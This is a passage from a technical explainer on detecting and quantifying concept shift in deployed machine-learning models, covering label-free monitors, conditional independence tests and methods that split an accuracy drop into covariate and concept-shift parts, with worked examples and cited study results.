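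*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher, using the teacher's predictions on the training inputs as labels. After deployment, both models predict the label of each new input, and a standard change detector tracks how often they differ. The hypothesis is that concept shift changes this rate. But as long as neither model is retrained, they differ on a fixed set of inputs, so the rate can change only if the probability of that set under P(X) changes.

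Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams, retraining the model on newly labelled data after each alarm. They scored predictions by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. On a stream of insect measurements with an abrupt change, STUDD scored 0.79, the same as a detector that had all the labels, while a model without retraining scored 0.56. On a stream of bike rentals, STUDD raised no alarm and scored 0.02, while the detector with labels scored 0.31.

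A monitor of the individual input features had a good score on the bike rentals (0.33), but it raised so many alarms that it used labels for 98% of the stream. Retraining at fixed intervals without a detector used just as many labels and also scored 0.33. A good score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a detector found a real change. The alarms are also hard to check directly, because in most real data nobody knows when the relation changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) addresses this by inserting known changes, including swapped class labels, into seven real data streams.

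Feature attributions divide a prediction among the inputs, for example into the contributions of a loan applicant's income and debts. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the distribution of these attributions in training with their distribution on new data. This comparison can reveal changes that are not visible in the outputs, as when higher incomes and higher debts cancel out in the final score. Mougan Navarro found it more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than comparing the data distributions. But attributions only describe how the model reaches its answer, so they are evidence of error only if we assume that the model is less accurate when it relies on its inputs in a new way.

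### Model disagreement and CALD

Models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrain them less. CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) builds on this idea for prior-fitted networks, a kind of neural network for tabular data. Developers train such a network in advance on millions of synthetic data sets. For a new problem, it takes the labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. CALD then works as follows:

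1. Set aside a small "anchor" set of labelled cases from the training distribution.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled inputs from the training distribution and record the network's answers.
3. Train the last part of the network for 50 small steps with two goals, which are to predict the correct labels on the anchor set and to contradict the recorded answers on the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, and reset the network.
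5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other batches from the training distribution until there are 50 recorded losses.
6. Do the same with a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss falls among the lowest 5% of the recorded values.

It may seem odd that a low loss is the warning sign. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the two goals conflict, because the network can hardly contradict itself on the batch without also getting similar anchor cases wrong. If the batch is very different, the network can do both. In symbols, one training step of size η changes the anchor loss by approximately

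−η‖gₐ‖² − η⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩

where gₐ and gₑ are the gradients of the anchor loss and the batch loss. For a familiar batch, the inner product ⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩ tends to be negative, which slows the fall of the anchor loss. For a very unfamiliar batch, it is close to zero. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the second goal, the AUROC dropped to exactly 0.5 on every data set they tried.

If the new batch comes from the training distribution, its anchor loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 values, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee requires settings fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main results using data they knew to be shifted, but a fixed rate did almost as well on average. They also prove that CALD can detect sufficiently extreme shifts under a certain condition, but that condition failed on all ten data sets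 where they checked it.

CALD was tested with two networks on the 14 natural shifts. With the better network for each shift, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. On four of the seven harmless shifts, it correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. Counting this way favors CALD, because anyone who deploys a monitor has to choose the network beforehand. On tissue images from different hospitals, CALD detected the shift every time with one network but only 19% of the time with the other. With either network, it almost always raised a false alarm on a bank's marketing data.

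The reason for such errors is that accuracy depends only on the cases that the model gets wrong. Let r(x,y) be the frequency of a case with input x and label y at test, divided by its frequency in training. Nguyen and colleagues show that

loss of accuracy = average over the training distribution of (r(x,y) − 1) × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right)

The colour classifier is wrong in 15% of cases in training and 90% at test, so r, the ratio of test to training probability, is 6 for these cases, and accuracy falls by (6 − 1) × 0.15 = 0.75. But the ratio for the colours is 1, because red and green are as common as before. Under covariate shift, r depends only on x, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. Under concept shift, r also depends on y, so unlabelled inputs alone are generally not enough. Nguyen and colleagues list concept shift as outside CALD's scope.

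Nguyen and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only if the network's average confidence had dropped as well, which reduced false alarms on harmless covariate shifts. With one network and a fixed learning rate, the method correctly raised no alarm on 83% of harmless shifts, up from 50%, and detected 77% of harmful ones, down from 80%. The added condition works only if the network's confidence still tracks its accuracy on the new data, which concept shift can prevent.

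### Do real concept shifts also change the inputs?

One counterargument is that pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, is rare. Cobb and Van Looveren accept that it cannot be identified from inputs alone. But unless there is reason to believe that P(X) stayed the same, they consider it a weaker assumption that a shift will change P(X) than that it won't.

Some causes of concept shift also change the inputs, which can make the shift detectable without labels. A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the label can change P(X) and P(Y|X) together, and spammers who adapt to a filter have to change their emails. Label shift usually causes concept shift and often changes the inputs too. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only the label frequencies, CALD reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of ten data sets. It missed the change on two others, where the classes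 have such similar inputs that changing their proportions hardly affected P(X).

Other causes don't change the inputs. When a legislature moves an eligibility threshold, for example, household incomes don't immediately change. Solozobov cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues (2024), which found that fully unsupervised detectors can't detect a change in P(Y|X) unless covariate shift accompanies it. So a team can rely on the reply only if it knows something about what might cause the shift.

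Even if the inputs change, the size of that change is a poor guide to the size of the concept shift. The two explanations for the rise in fevers produce the same P(X) but have opposite effects on P(Y|X). P(X) also changes all the time for harmless reasons. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a skin lesion model whose patients' ages vary with the time of day. They suggest configuring the monitor to ignore changes that age can explain, which reduces false alarms but does not help detect concept shift.

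It therefore makes sense to collect some labels when a label-free method raises an alarm, and to check a few regularly even when there is no alarm. A handful can be enough to detect a large shift, and some methods combine them with the many unlabelled inputs. Ten labelled test pictures would show that the colour classifier is failing. If its accuracy were still 85%, it would get three or fewer right in only about one in 7,000 such samples. At its actual accuracy of 10%, this happens 99% of the time.

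## How can a changed label relation be tested when labels are available?

Once some test cases have labels, we can compare the two label relations directly. The difficulty is that a small labelled sample can make them look different by chance. A statistical test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed:

P_train(Y|Z) = P_test(Y|Z) for every value of Z that occurs in both distributions

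Z can be a model's features or the full input. The test rejects the hypothesis that the label relation is the same in training and test if the data would be too surprising under that hypothesis. Its false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is the probability of rejecting when the relation is the same. Its power is the probability of rejecting when the relation has changed.

If the labelled examples are pooled and each is marked with its environment E, the null hypothesis means that E adds no information about the label Y once Z is known. This is conditional independence of Y and E given Z, which holds exactly when the conditional mutual information I(Y;E|Z) is zero. Any test of conditional independence is therefore a candidate for detecting concept shift.

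The theory of these tests usually assumes random draws from the pool, so the number of examples from each environment is random too. In practice, both numbers are fixed. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) corrects this small mismatch by drawing random group sizes slightly below the real ones and discarding the surplus examples. With 1,000 examples per environment, and at most a 1% risk for each group that the drawn size exceeds the number available, the method keeps 1,778 of the 2,000.

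### Why an ordinary two-sample test is not enough

An ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (Z,Y) checks whether their joint distribution has changed. A change in P(Z) changes the joint distribution even when P(Y|Z) stays the same, so a rejection could mean covariate shift, concept shift or both.

One such test trains a classifier to guess whether a labelled example comes from training or test. If the two sets are equally large and nothing has changed, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy on new examples. For the coloured digits, the best possible classifier tells training examples from actual test examples with 87.5% accuracy. The best possible accuracy is 69% for the imagined test set from the previous section, which has the same pictures as the actual one but keeps the label probabilities from training. Both figures are far above 50%, but only the actual test set involves concept shift.

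Lee and colleagues correct for this by giving each test example the weight

r(z) = P_train(z) / P_test(z)

Red pictures of the digits 0–4 make up 33.75% of the training set and 15% of the test set, so each one in the test set gets a weight of 2.25. The weighted test set has the same mix of pictures as the training set, and only the labels can still differ.

| Best accuracy at telling training from test | Actual test set | Imagined test set |
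|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 87.5% | 69% |
| With weights | 83.5% | 50% |

For real data we have to estimate the weights, and errors in them look like concept shift. Lee and colleagues therefore use about four times as much data to estimate the weights as they do for the comparison.

A joint test can also miss concept shift. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, prove this for the MMD test when both groups have the same inputs. If Z has very many dimensions, all pairs of inputs become about equally dissimilar, and the MMD compares only the label frequencies, which don't change in the coloured digits.

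### Counting examples

If Z takes only a few values, we can estimate I(Y;E|Z) by counting. Let N(z,y,e) be the number of examples with features z, label y and environment e, and leave out a letter to sum over it. With n examples in total,

Î(Y;E|Z) = (1/n) Σ N(z,y,e) log [ N(z,y,e) N(z) / (N(z,y) N(z,e)) ]

G = 2n × Î(Y;E|Z)

If the null hypothesis is true and the counts are not too small, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which are

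(values of Z) × (labels − 1) × (environments − 1)

A value of Z that occurs in only one environment adds nothing to G and should be left out of this count.

Colour has two values, so there are 2 degrees of freedom, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.99. Suppose we have 240 labelled pictures from each of the two training environments, in exactly the expected proportions. Label 0 applies to 108 of the 120 red pictures in the first environment and 96 of the 120 in the second. The green pictures have the same counts with the labels swapped. Î is then 0.00997 nats and G is 9.57, which is above the threshold. If the label relation were the same in both environments, a value this high would occur in about 0.8% of samples.

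Real samples scatter around these proportions, so we need to know how often G would exceed the threshold. Under a real shift, G approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is shifted upwards by an amount governed by 2n × I(Y;E|Z). For 80% power, this quantity has to be 9.63 with 2 degrees of freedom and 11.94 with 4. Solving for n gives

n = 9.63 / (2 × 0.00997) ≈ 480

| Comparison | Features | Shift in nats | Degrees of freedom | Examples for 80% power |
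|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two training environments | Colour | 0.00997 | 2 | 480 |
| Two training environments | Colour and digit | 0.00854 | 4 | 700 |
| Training and test | Colour | 0.283 | 2 | 17 |
| Training and test | Colour and digit | 0.219 | 4 | 27 |

The change between the training environments, which could warn of the shift, is thus much harder to detect than the shift itself. With 100 examples from the two training environments, the test would miss the change in colour more than three quarters of the time. A non-significant result from a sample of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the relation is stable.

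The figure of 17 is rough because only about six of those examples come from the test distribution and perhaps three of them are red, which is too few for the chi-squared approximation to be reliable. It is safer to find the threshold for G by shuffling, as with the MMD, but only among pictures of the same colour. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for any sample size.

The estimate Î is also biased upwards. Without any shift, G averages about its degrees of freedom, so Î averages about (degrees of freedom)/(2n). For a feature with 100 values, two labels, two environments and 1,000 examples, this is 0.05 nats, five times the real shift in colour between the training environments. Subtracting (degrees of freedom)/(2n) from Î removes most of the bias if the counts are reasonably large.

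### Estimating the shift for neural features

Counting does not work when Z is a feature vector from a neural network. Hardly any two examples share a vector, so every cell contains a single example, and Î is zero whatever the labels are.

The usual way out is to train two predictors of the label, q₁(Y|Z) and q₂(Y|Z,E), where only the second knows the environment. The log loss of a predictor is the average of −log q(y) over new examples. With perfect predictors the two losses would be H(Y|Z) and H(Y|Z,E), and the difference between these is I(Y;E|Z). Real predictors also have an avoidable error, the average KL divergence introduced earlier. On a large held-out set, therefore,

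(loss of q₁) − (loss of q₂) = I(Y;E|Z) + (error of q₁) − (error of q₂)

Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference between the two losses can be larger or smaller than the difference between the entropies.

Suppose Z is the digit, whose relation to the label never changes, so the correct estimate is zero. If q₁ is too cautious and gives the more likely label a probability of 65% instead of 75%, its error is 0.023 nats. With a perfect q₂, the estimate is then also 0.023 nats, more than twice the true shift in colour's relation to the label between the training environments. Now suppose Z is the colour, whose relation to the label does change, and q₂ never learns to use the environment. The two predictors are then the same, and the estimate is zero. If q₂ also overfits, the estimate becomes negative.

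The estimate would be a lower bound if q₁ were perfect, and an upper bound if q₂ were. It makes sense to give both predictors the same architecture and tuning so that their errors are similar, but the errors may not cancel.

DetectShift, introduced in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022), has the same problem. It uses two classifiers that predict which data set a case comes from instead of its label. One uses the input and the label, the other only the input. Each classifier's odds for "test" against "training", corrected for the sizes of the two sets, estimate a ratio of probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over held-out test cases estimates a KL divergence. Subtracting the divergence for the inputs from the one for inputs and labels leaves the part due to P(Y|X), which is again a difference between two imperfect estimates.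 The result is also on another scale, because DetectShift compares test with training directly and not with the pool. For the colour feature it would be 1.40 nats instead of 0.283.

### Why no test works for every continuous feature

A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. Suppose Z is continuous and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that the test then has power of at most 5% against every distribution that violates the null, however large the sample. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

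The proof encodes one variable in another. Suppose Z is a single number, and the relation between Z and a yes-or-no label differs between two environments. Suppose we then change the tenth decimal of every Z so that it is even for "yes" and odd for "no". The new Z determines the label in the same way in both environments, so the null hypothesis is true. But no value has moved by more than a billionth, so a test that rejects on the original data will almost certainly also reject on the altered data, where the rejection is a false alarm.

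A test that inspects only the tenth decimal would miss a code hidden elsewhere. Shah and Peters show that any given test will fail to detect the code in at least one of the many possible hiding places.

Their theorem allows the other two variables to be discrete, so it covers a class label and a recorded environment, but it assumes random draws from the pool. Lee and colleagues prove the same result for two samples of fixed size with continuous inputs and labels, where a test that is valid for all distributions again has no power against any alternative. Ordinary two-sample tests don't have this limitation, because shuffling examples between the two samples controls false alarms for every distribution and still leaves power against many changes.

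Every useful test has to assume that features don't contain hidden information in, for example, their tenth decimal place. Nobody expects real features to contain such information, but if the assumption is wrong, the test's stated false-alarm rate may be wrong too. The theorem does not apply to discrete features because the same value occurs repeatedly, which is why the G-test works for colours.

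### Assumptions that restore power

The simplest assumption is smoothness, meaning that P(Y|Z) barely changes between neighbouring values of Z. We can then group the values into bins and apply the G-test. The bins must be narrow because if the label probability rises within a bin and the test cases lie towards its upper end, covariate shift inside the bin looks like concept shift.

Shah and Peters prefer an assumption about the quality of two regressions, which statisticians are used to judging. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) codes the label and the environment as 0 or 1 and works as follows:

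1. Predict the label from Z, and separately predict the environment from Z.
2. For each example, multiply the two prediction errors.
3. Divide the average product by its standard error, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

Under the null hypothesis, the products average to zero. The test is valid for large samples, under mild further conditions, if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n. A very good model of the environment can also make up for a mediocre model of the label.

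However, the GCM only detects changes that have the same direction on average. It misses the change in the coloured digits because, from the first training environment to the second, label 1 becomes 10 percentage points more common among red pictures and 10 points less common among green ones, so the products cancel. Shah and Peters allow the user to transform the label first, using any function of Y and Z chosen before seeing the data. For the coloured digits, we would have to suspect the colour in advance and replace the label by "agrees with the colour". The share of pictures for which this is true falls from 90% to 80%, and about 390 examples are enough to detect the change with 80% power.

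A third option is to know how the examples were selected. Let e(z) be the probability that an example with features z in the pool comes from training. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, use it in a kernel test:

1. In each environment, estimate how the label distribution depends on Z, using a regression based on the similarity between examples. Compute a distance S between the two estimates.
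2. Reassign the environments at random, giving each example to "training" with odds based on e(z), while keeping both group sizes fixed.
3. Recompute S, and repeat this many times.
4. Reject if the original S is among the largest 5% of all the values.

With twice as many training as test examples, a red picture of a digit 0–4 has e(z) = 0.82 and a red picture of a digit 5–9 has 0.48. The reassigned groups therefore reproduce the covariate shift but contain no concept shift. If e(z) is known and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size. A poor regression in step 1 reduces the test's power but does not affect this guarantee. The guarantee is useful for planned studies, where somebody chose the selection probabilities. In other studies, e(z) has to be estimated and the guarantee no longer applies.

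Hu and Lei's 2024 conformal test relies on estimated ratios instead. It trains classifiers on part of the data to tell the environments apart, and uses them to estimate how much P(Z) and P(Y|Z) differ between environments. It then scores each remaining example by how typical it is of one environment rather than the other, and compares every training score with every test score, weighting the test examples by r(z) as above. If the label relation is unchanged, the test score should be higher in half of the weighted pairs.

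Generative models avoid ratios altogether. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, proceed like this:

1. Train one generator per environment that produces random labels for a given input.
2. Feed held-out inputs from each environment into the generator of the other one.
3. Compare the real and the generated labels at the same inputs. Multiply the discrepancies from the two environments, and search for the kernel functions that make the average product largest.
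4. Estimate how large this maximum would be by chance, by recomputing it with random weights on the examples.

If the relation is the same, each generator should produce realistic labels for the other environment. Because the test multiplies the two discrepancies, the generators' errors largely cancel under the null hypothesis. The false-alarm rate is correct if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

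### How the tests perform in simulations

Gao and colleagues compared their test with four versions of the conformal test, using 1,000 examples per group and 500 runs. They adjusted the power figures to a 5% false-alarm rate for every method.

The conformal test was more powerful than the generative test when there were five inputs and only the average of a numerical label changed. When the average changed by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the best version of the conformal test had a power of 56%, compared with 6 to 7% for the generative test, depending on the generator. When the change was half the noise's standard deviation, the conformal test's power was 100% and the generative test's was 65 to 72%.

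The results reversed in favor of the generative test when the noise in the label doubled, there were 100 inputs and the inputs shifted as well. Two versions of the conformal test raised false alarms in 40% and 53% of runs instead of 5%. The other two had acceptable false-alarm rates but no power. The generative test raised false alarms in 4 to 5% of runs and had a power of 31 to 49%, rising to almost 100% when the noise tripled. With 100 inputs but no covariate shift, one version of the conformal test had worked well (5% false alarms, 70% power), so poorly estimated ratios probably caused the conformal test's failures.

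Gao and colleagues' experiment with face photographs is less convincing. They tested whether the relation between image features and age differs between intact photographs and degraded ones, the most extreme being pure noise. For noise, their test nearly always rejected the hypothesis that the relation was the same, while the conformal tests rarely did. But the features of faces and random pixels probably don't overlap, so the generators have to extrapolate, and a rejection is weak evidence of concept shift.

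Jin and colleagues studied paired data, in which every input has two labels, for example a real one and one generated by a model under evaluation. Their own test also uses generators, which must eventually become accurate but can do so at any speed. In the simulation, the first label was a signal plus noise, and the second was the same except that the signal's sign was reversed in some cases. The signal depended on only one or two input variables. The table shows the power with 800 pairs and 40% of signs reversed.

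| Number of inputs | Generative test | Nearest-neighbour test | Kernel test of Moskvichev and colleagues | Joint MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 28% |
| 200 | 90% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

All four methods had false-alarm rates between 3% and 6%. As the theory predicts, the joint MMD test did no better than chance with 200 inputs, because reversing a symmetric signal does not change the label frequencies. The comparison puts the joint MMD and kernel tests at somewhat of a disadvantage, because both need independent samples and so could use only one label from each pair. The setting also favors generators that can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. When the signal was spread over 21 of 200 inputs and there were 21 labels, the generative test had a power of 14% and the joint MMD test 13%.

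Moskvichev and colleagues tried three versions of their kernel statistic, which differ in how strongly they emphasize common inputs. With 100 examples per group, the version without this emphasis had the most power in one simulation and the least in another. They suggest choosing the version on a separate part of the data, which protects against the worst choice but leaves fewer examples for the test.

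For a handful of discrete features, few tests do better than the G-test. A kernel or conformal test is a reasonable choice for a few continuous inputs, and generative tests are worth considering for hundreds of inputs. To check the false-alarm rate of any of these tests, one can split the training data into two groups with a similar covariate shift between them but the same P(Y|Z) by construction.

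### Is the difference large enough to matter?

With enough data, any test that has some power detects differences too small to matter. Suppose a feature predicts the label correctly 85.5% of the time in one environment and 84.5% in the other. The G-test needs about 49,000 examples to detect this difference with 80% power. With a million, it would detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. Few pairs of hospitals or years are that similar, so the null hypothesis of exact equality is almost certainly false.

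Dette, Möllenhoff and Wied (2025), in *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions*, therefore test a different null hypothesis, that the distance between the two relations is at most some threshold Δ. For a numerical label and a fixed input x, they integrate the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions over a range of label values. The test rejects if

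(estimated squared distance) > Δ² + 1.75 × V

V measures how much the estimate fluctuates when one recomputes it on growing portions of the data, from the first tenth to the whole. As the sample grows, the probability of rejection approaches 0% if the true distance is below Δ, 5% if it equals Δ, and 100% if it is above Δ. The method assumes a particular form for the label distribution, and its result applies only to the chosen x.

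Choosing Δ requires knowledge of the subject. When Dette and colleagues compared German incomes in 2013 and 2020, they set Δ to the distance that would result if all incomes had risen only as much as consumer prices. For a deployed model, a natural choice is the largest change whose effect on the model's errors is tolerable.

For yes-or-no labels, the change can be measured as the difference between two proportions. Suppose changes of up to 5 percentage points are acceptable. The colour's agreement with the label differs by 10 points between the training environments. Showing with 80% power that this difference exceeds 5 points takes about 1,240 examples, compared with 390 to show that there is any difference. These figures are for a single test, and a team that repeats it every week will eventually get a false alarm unless it adjusts the threshold.

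Showing that a relation is stable requires swapping the hypotheses and rejecting the null hypothesis that the difference is larger than Δ. For the digit, establishing with 80% power that the difference is below 5 points would take about 2,570 examples from the two training environments.

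## How much of a drop in accuracy comes from concept shift?

A statistical test can show that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but not how much the change reduced accuracy. Accuracy also falls for other reasons, for example because a hospital starts to see more patients whose outcomes were always hard to predict. These causes need different fixes, so it is useful to estimate how much each contributed to the drop.

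### Comparing errors on shared inputs

To isolate the effect of concept shift, we can hold the mix of inputs fixed and change only the label relation. The difficulty is choosing the mix. Some inputs may be common in training and hardly occur at test, or the other way round, and for these we know only one of the two relations. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore use a third mix, the shared distribution. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in training and at test, its frequency in the shared distribution is

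s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high for inputs that are common in both data sets and zero for inputs that are missing from either. Now let L_train(x) and L_test(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x, under the training and the test relation. The method, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), writes the rise in loss from training to test as a sum of three terms:

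1. (average of L_train over the shared inputs) − (average of L_train over the training inputs)
2. (average of L_test over the shared inputs) − (average of L_train over the shared inputs)
3. (average of L_test over the test inputs) − (average of L_test over the shared inputs)

The middle term is the part due to concept shift. The other two come from the change in inputs. The first is large if the test data contain more of the inputs that were already difficult in training, and the third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

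Suppose a model makes predictions for younger and older patients. Younger patients make up 80% of the training data and 40% of the test data, and the model's error rate for them rises from 10% to 20%. The error rate for older patients stays at 30%. The formula gives younger patients a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 and older patients a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15, which become 64% and 36% when rescaled to sum to 100%.

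| Mix of younger and older patients | Label relation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training (80/20) | Training | 14.0% |
| Shared (64/36) | Training | 17.2% |
| Shared (64/36) | Test | 23.6% |
| Test (40/60) | Test | 26.0% |

The total rise of 0.12 splits into 0.032, 0.064 and 0.024, so concept shift accounts for slightly more than half of it.

Nobody can draw cases directly from the shared distribution, so Cai and colleagues reweight the real data to match it. They train a domain classifier to estimate, from the input alone, how likely a case is to come from the test data. In an even mix of the two data sets, this probability is q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)), which is the weight that a training case needs. A test case gets one minus the probability. If the data sets differ in size, a simple correction restores the even mix. The method still needs test labels to measure the model's loss, but far fewer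 than training a new model would require.

DISDE's result depends heavily on the domain classifier. A classifier that had learned nothing would give every case the same weight. Reweighting would then leave the data unchanged, and DISDE would attribute the whole drop to concept shift.

The formula for s(x) is also a choice. In the example, taking the smaller of p(x) and q(x) instead would raise the concept shift term from 6.4 to 6.7 points, and taking their sum wherever both are reasonably large would lower it to 6.0. Cai and colleagues found that such changes made little difference to their conclusions.

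### Census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues first tried DISDE on 2018 US census data. They trained a random forest on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and when they applied it in Maryland, accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The second term, concept shift, accounted for 6.3 percentage points (standard error 1.0), about three quarters of the drop. The first and third terms accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points (standard error 0.7 for each).

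They knew why, because they had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. When they added it and retrained the model in West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This shows that DISDE can detect the effect of a missing variable, though somebody still has to guess which variable it is. Education also makes employment easier to predict in general, so not all of the nine-point gain comes from a more stable relation between the features and employment.

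Two further experiments had only covariate shift. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the three DISDE terms were 0.2, 0.0 and 17.2 points. When it contained too many young people, they were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2. The second term, which measures concept shift, was correctly close to zero in both cases. Cai and colleagues took the larger first term in the second experiment as a sign that reweighting the existing data might help, and reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. But the third term was still the largest, so the terms alone would not have made reweighting the obvious choice.

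DISDE also works with a representation Z in place of the input X. Cai and colleagues used this to study land-use classification from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make training and test images hard to tell apart.

| Part of the accuracy drop, in points | ERM | DANN |
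|---|---|---|
| Harder features (first term) | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Change in the label relation (middle term) | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| New features (third term) | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the two feature terms from 7.4 to 1.7 points, as it was designed to do. But making the features look alike also changed how they related to the label, so the loss due to a changed P(Y|Z) grew by almost as much, and accuracy on the test images did not improve.

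The standard error of the middle terms is 0.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the contrast. The domain classifier might explain part of it, because Cai and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple linear model, while DANN trains its features to make a domain classifier fail. Any differences that the regression didn't detect would have been counted in the middle term.

### The answer depends on the features

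The coloured digits show how much the choice of Z matters. The next table gives the results of DISDE with the exact probabilities, so there is no estimation error. The imagined test set again has no concept shift.

| Classifier | Test set | Z | First term | Middle term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Actual | Picture | 5.6 | 65.5 | 3.9 | 75 |
| Colour | Actual | Colour | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
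| Colour | Imagined | Picture | 5.6 | 0 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| Colour | Imagined | Colour | 0 | 10.9 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Colour | Actual | Digit | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

In the imagined test set, the relation between picture and label is the same as in training, so the middle term is zero if Z is the full picture. If Z is the colour, the middle term contains the entire loss. Both results are correct, because red pictures now mostly show high digits, which makes red a weaker sign of label 0, although nothing has changed for any particular red 7. Someone who sees only the second result might look for a new labelling rule that doesn't exist.

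In the last row, Z is the digit, and the middle term is 75 points even though the digit's relation to the label never changes. The middle term covers every change in inputs and labels among cases with the same Z, including changes in parts of the input that Z leaves out. Here it includes the change in how often a given digit is red. The middle term therefore measures the drop in accuracy caused by latent concept shift only if Z contains everything the model uses for its prediction.

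### Dividing the drop by cause, variable or subgroup

Other methods change the inputs and the label relation one after the other instead of using a shared distribution, and their result depends on the order. If we change the patients' label relation first, we weight the younger patients' extra errors by their share of the training data, and concept shift accounts for 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of the drop in accuracy. If we change the mix of patients first, we use their share of the test data, and concept shift accounts for 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

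*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains a credit scoring model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to concept shift. A mistake in either of the first two steps would therefore also be counted as concept shift.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) average over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. For the patients, the players are P(X) and P(Y|X), and the average attributes (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points to concept shift. A causal graph, which records which variables directly affect which others, allows a finer division. Zhang and colleagues then treat each variable's distribution given its direct causes as a separate player. In the coloured digits, the digit affects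 the label and the label affects the colour. Only the label's effect on the colour changes, so it accounts for the colour classifier's entire 75-point drop in accuracy.

This method requires somebody to know the causal graph, and the data must include every variable in it. A wrong graph can produce wrong contributions. In the influenza example, a model that predicts influenza for every patient with a fever is wrong about 10% of patients both in autumn and in the epidemic. If the graph has the disease causing the fever, only the frequency of influenza has changed, and its contribution is zero because the model's error rate is 10% for patients with and without influenza. If the graph has the fever causing the disease, the same data yield a covariate shift that lowers accuracy by 7.8 points and a concept shift that raises it by 7.8. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a linear model,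 and note that observational data generally aren't enough to determine the direction.

They tested the method on a model of deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwestern US and applied in the South, using only 250 Southern cases. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew age should matter. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this to age. Training on additional older patients from the Midwest closed 36.6% of the gap. The result supports the method, although the experimenters had again created the cause themselves.

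Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, present a method that doesn't need a causal graph between individual variables. They first split the drop into parts due to changes in background variables such as age and sex, in the remaining inputs, and in the relation between inputs and labels. Then they measure how well a change involving only certain variables would reproduce the pattern of gains and losses across different kinds of cases, and use Shapley values to give each variable a share. The method also provides confidence intervals, which matter when there are few test labels.

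One of their models predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% for general patients to 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. Comparing each variable's average in the two groups was of little use, because nearly all of them differed significantly. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians, because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

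The other model predicts who has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, this time mostly because of concept shift, and income was by far the most important variable.

An average can hide a lot, though. A model may lose two points overall and twenty for some group of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore replace the division of the average with a test for harmed subgroups, which they call SHIFT. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable rise in loss. For concept shift, the test then works as follows:

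1. On one part of the data, estimate the model's loss for each input under the training and the test relation.
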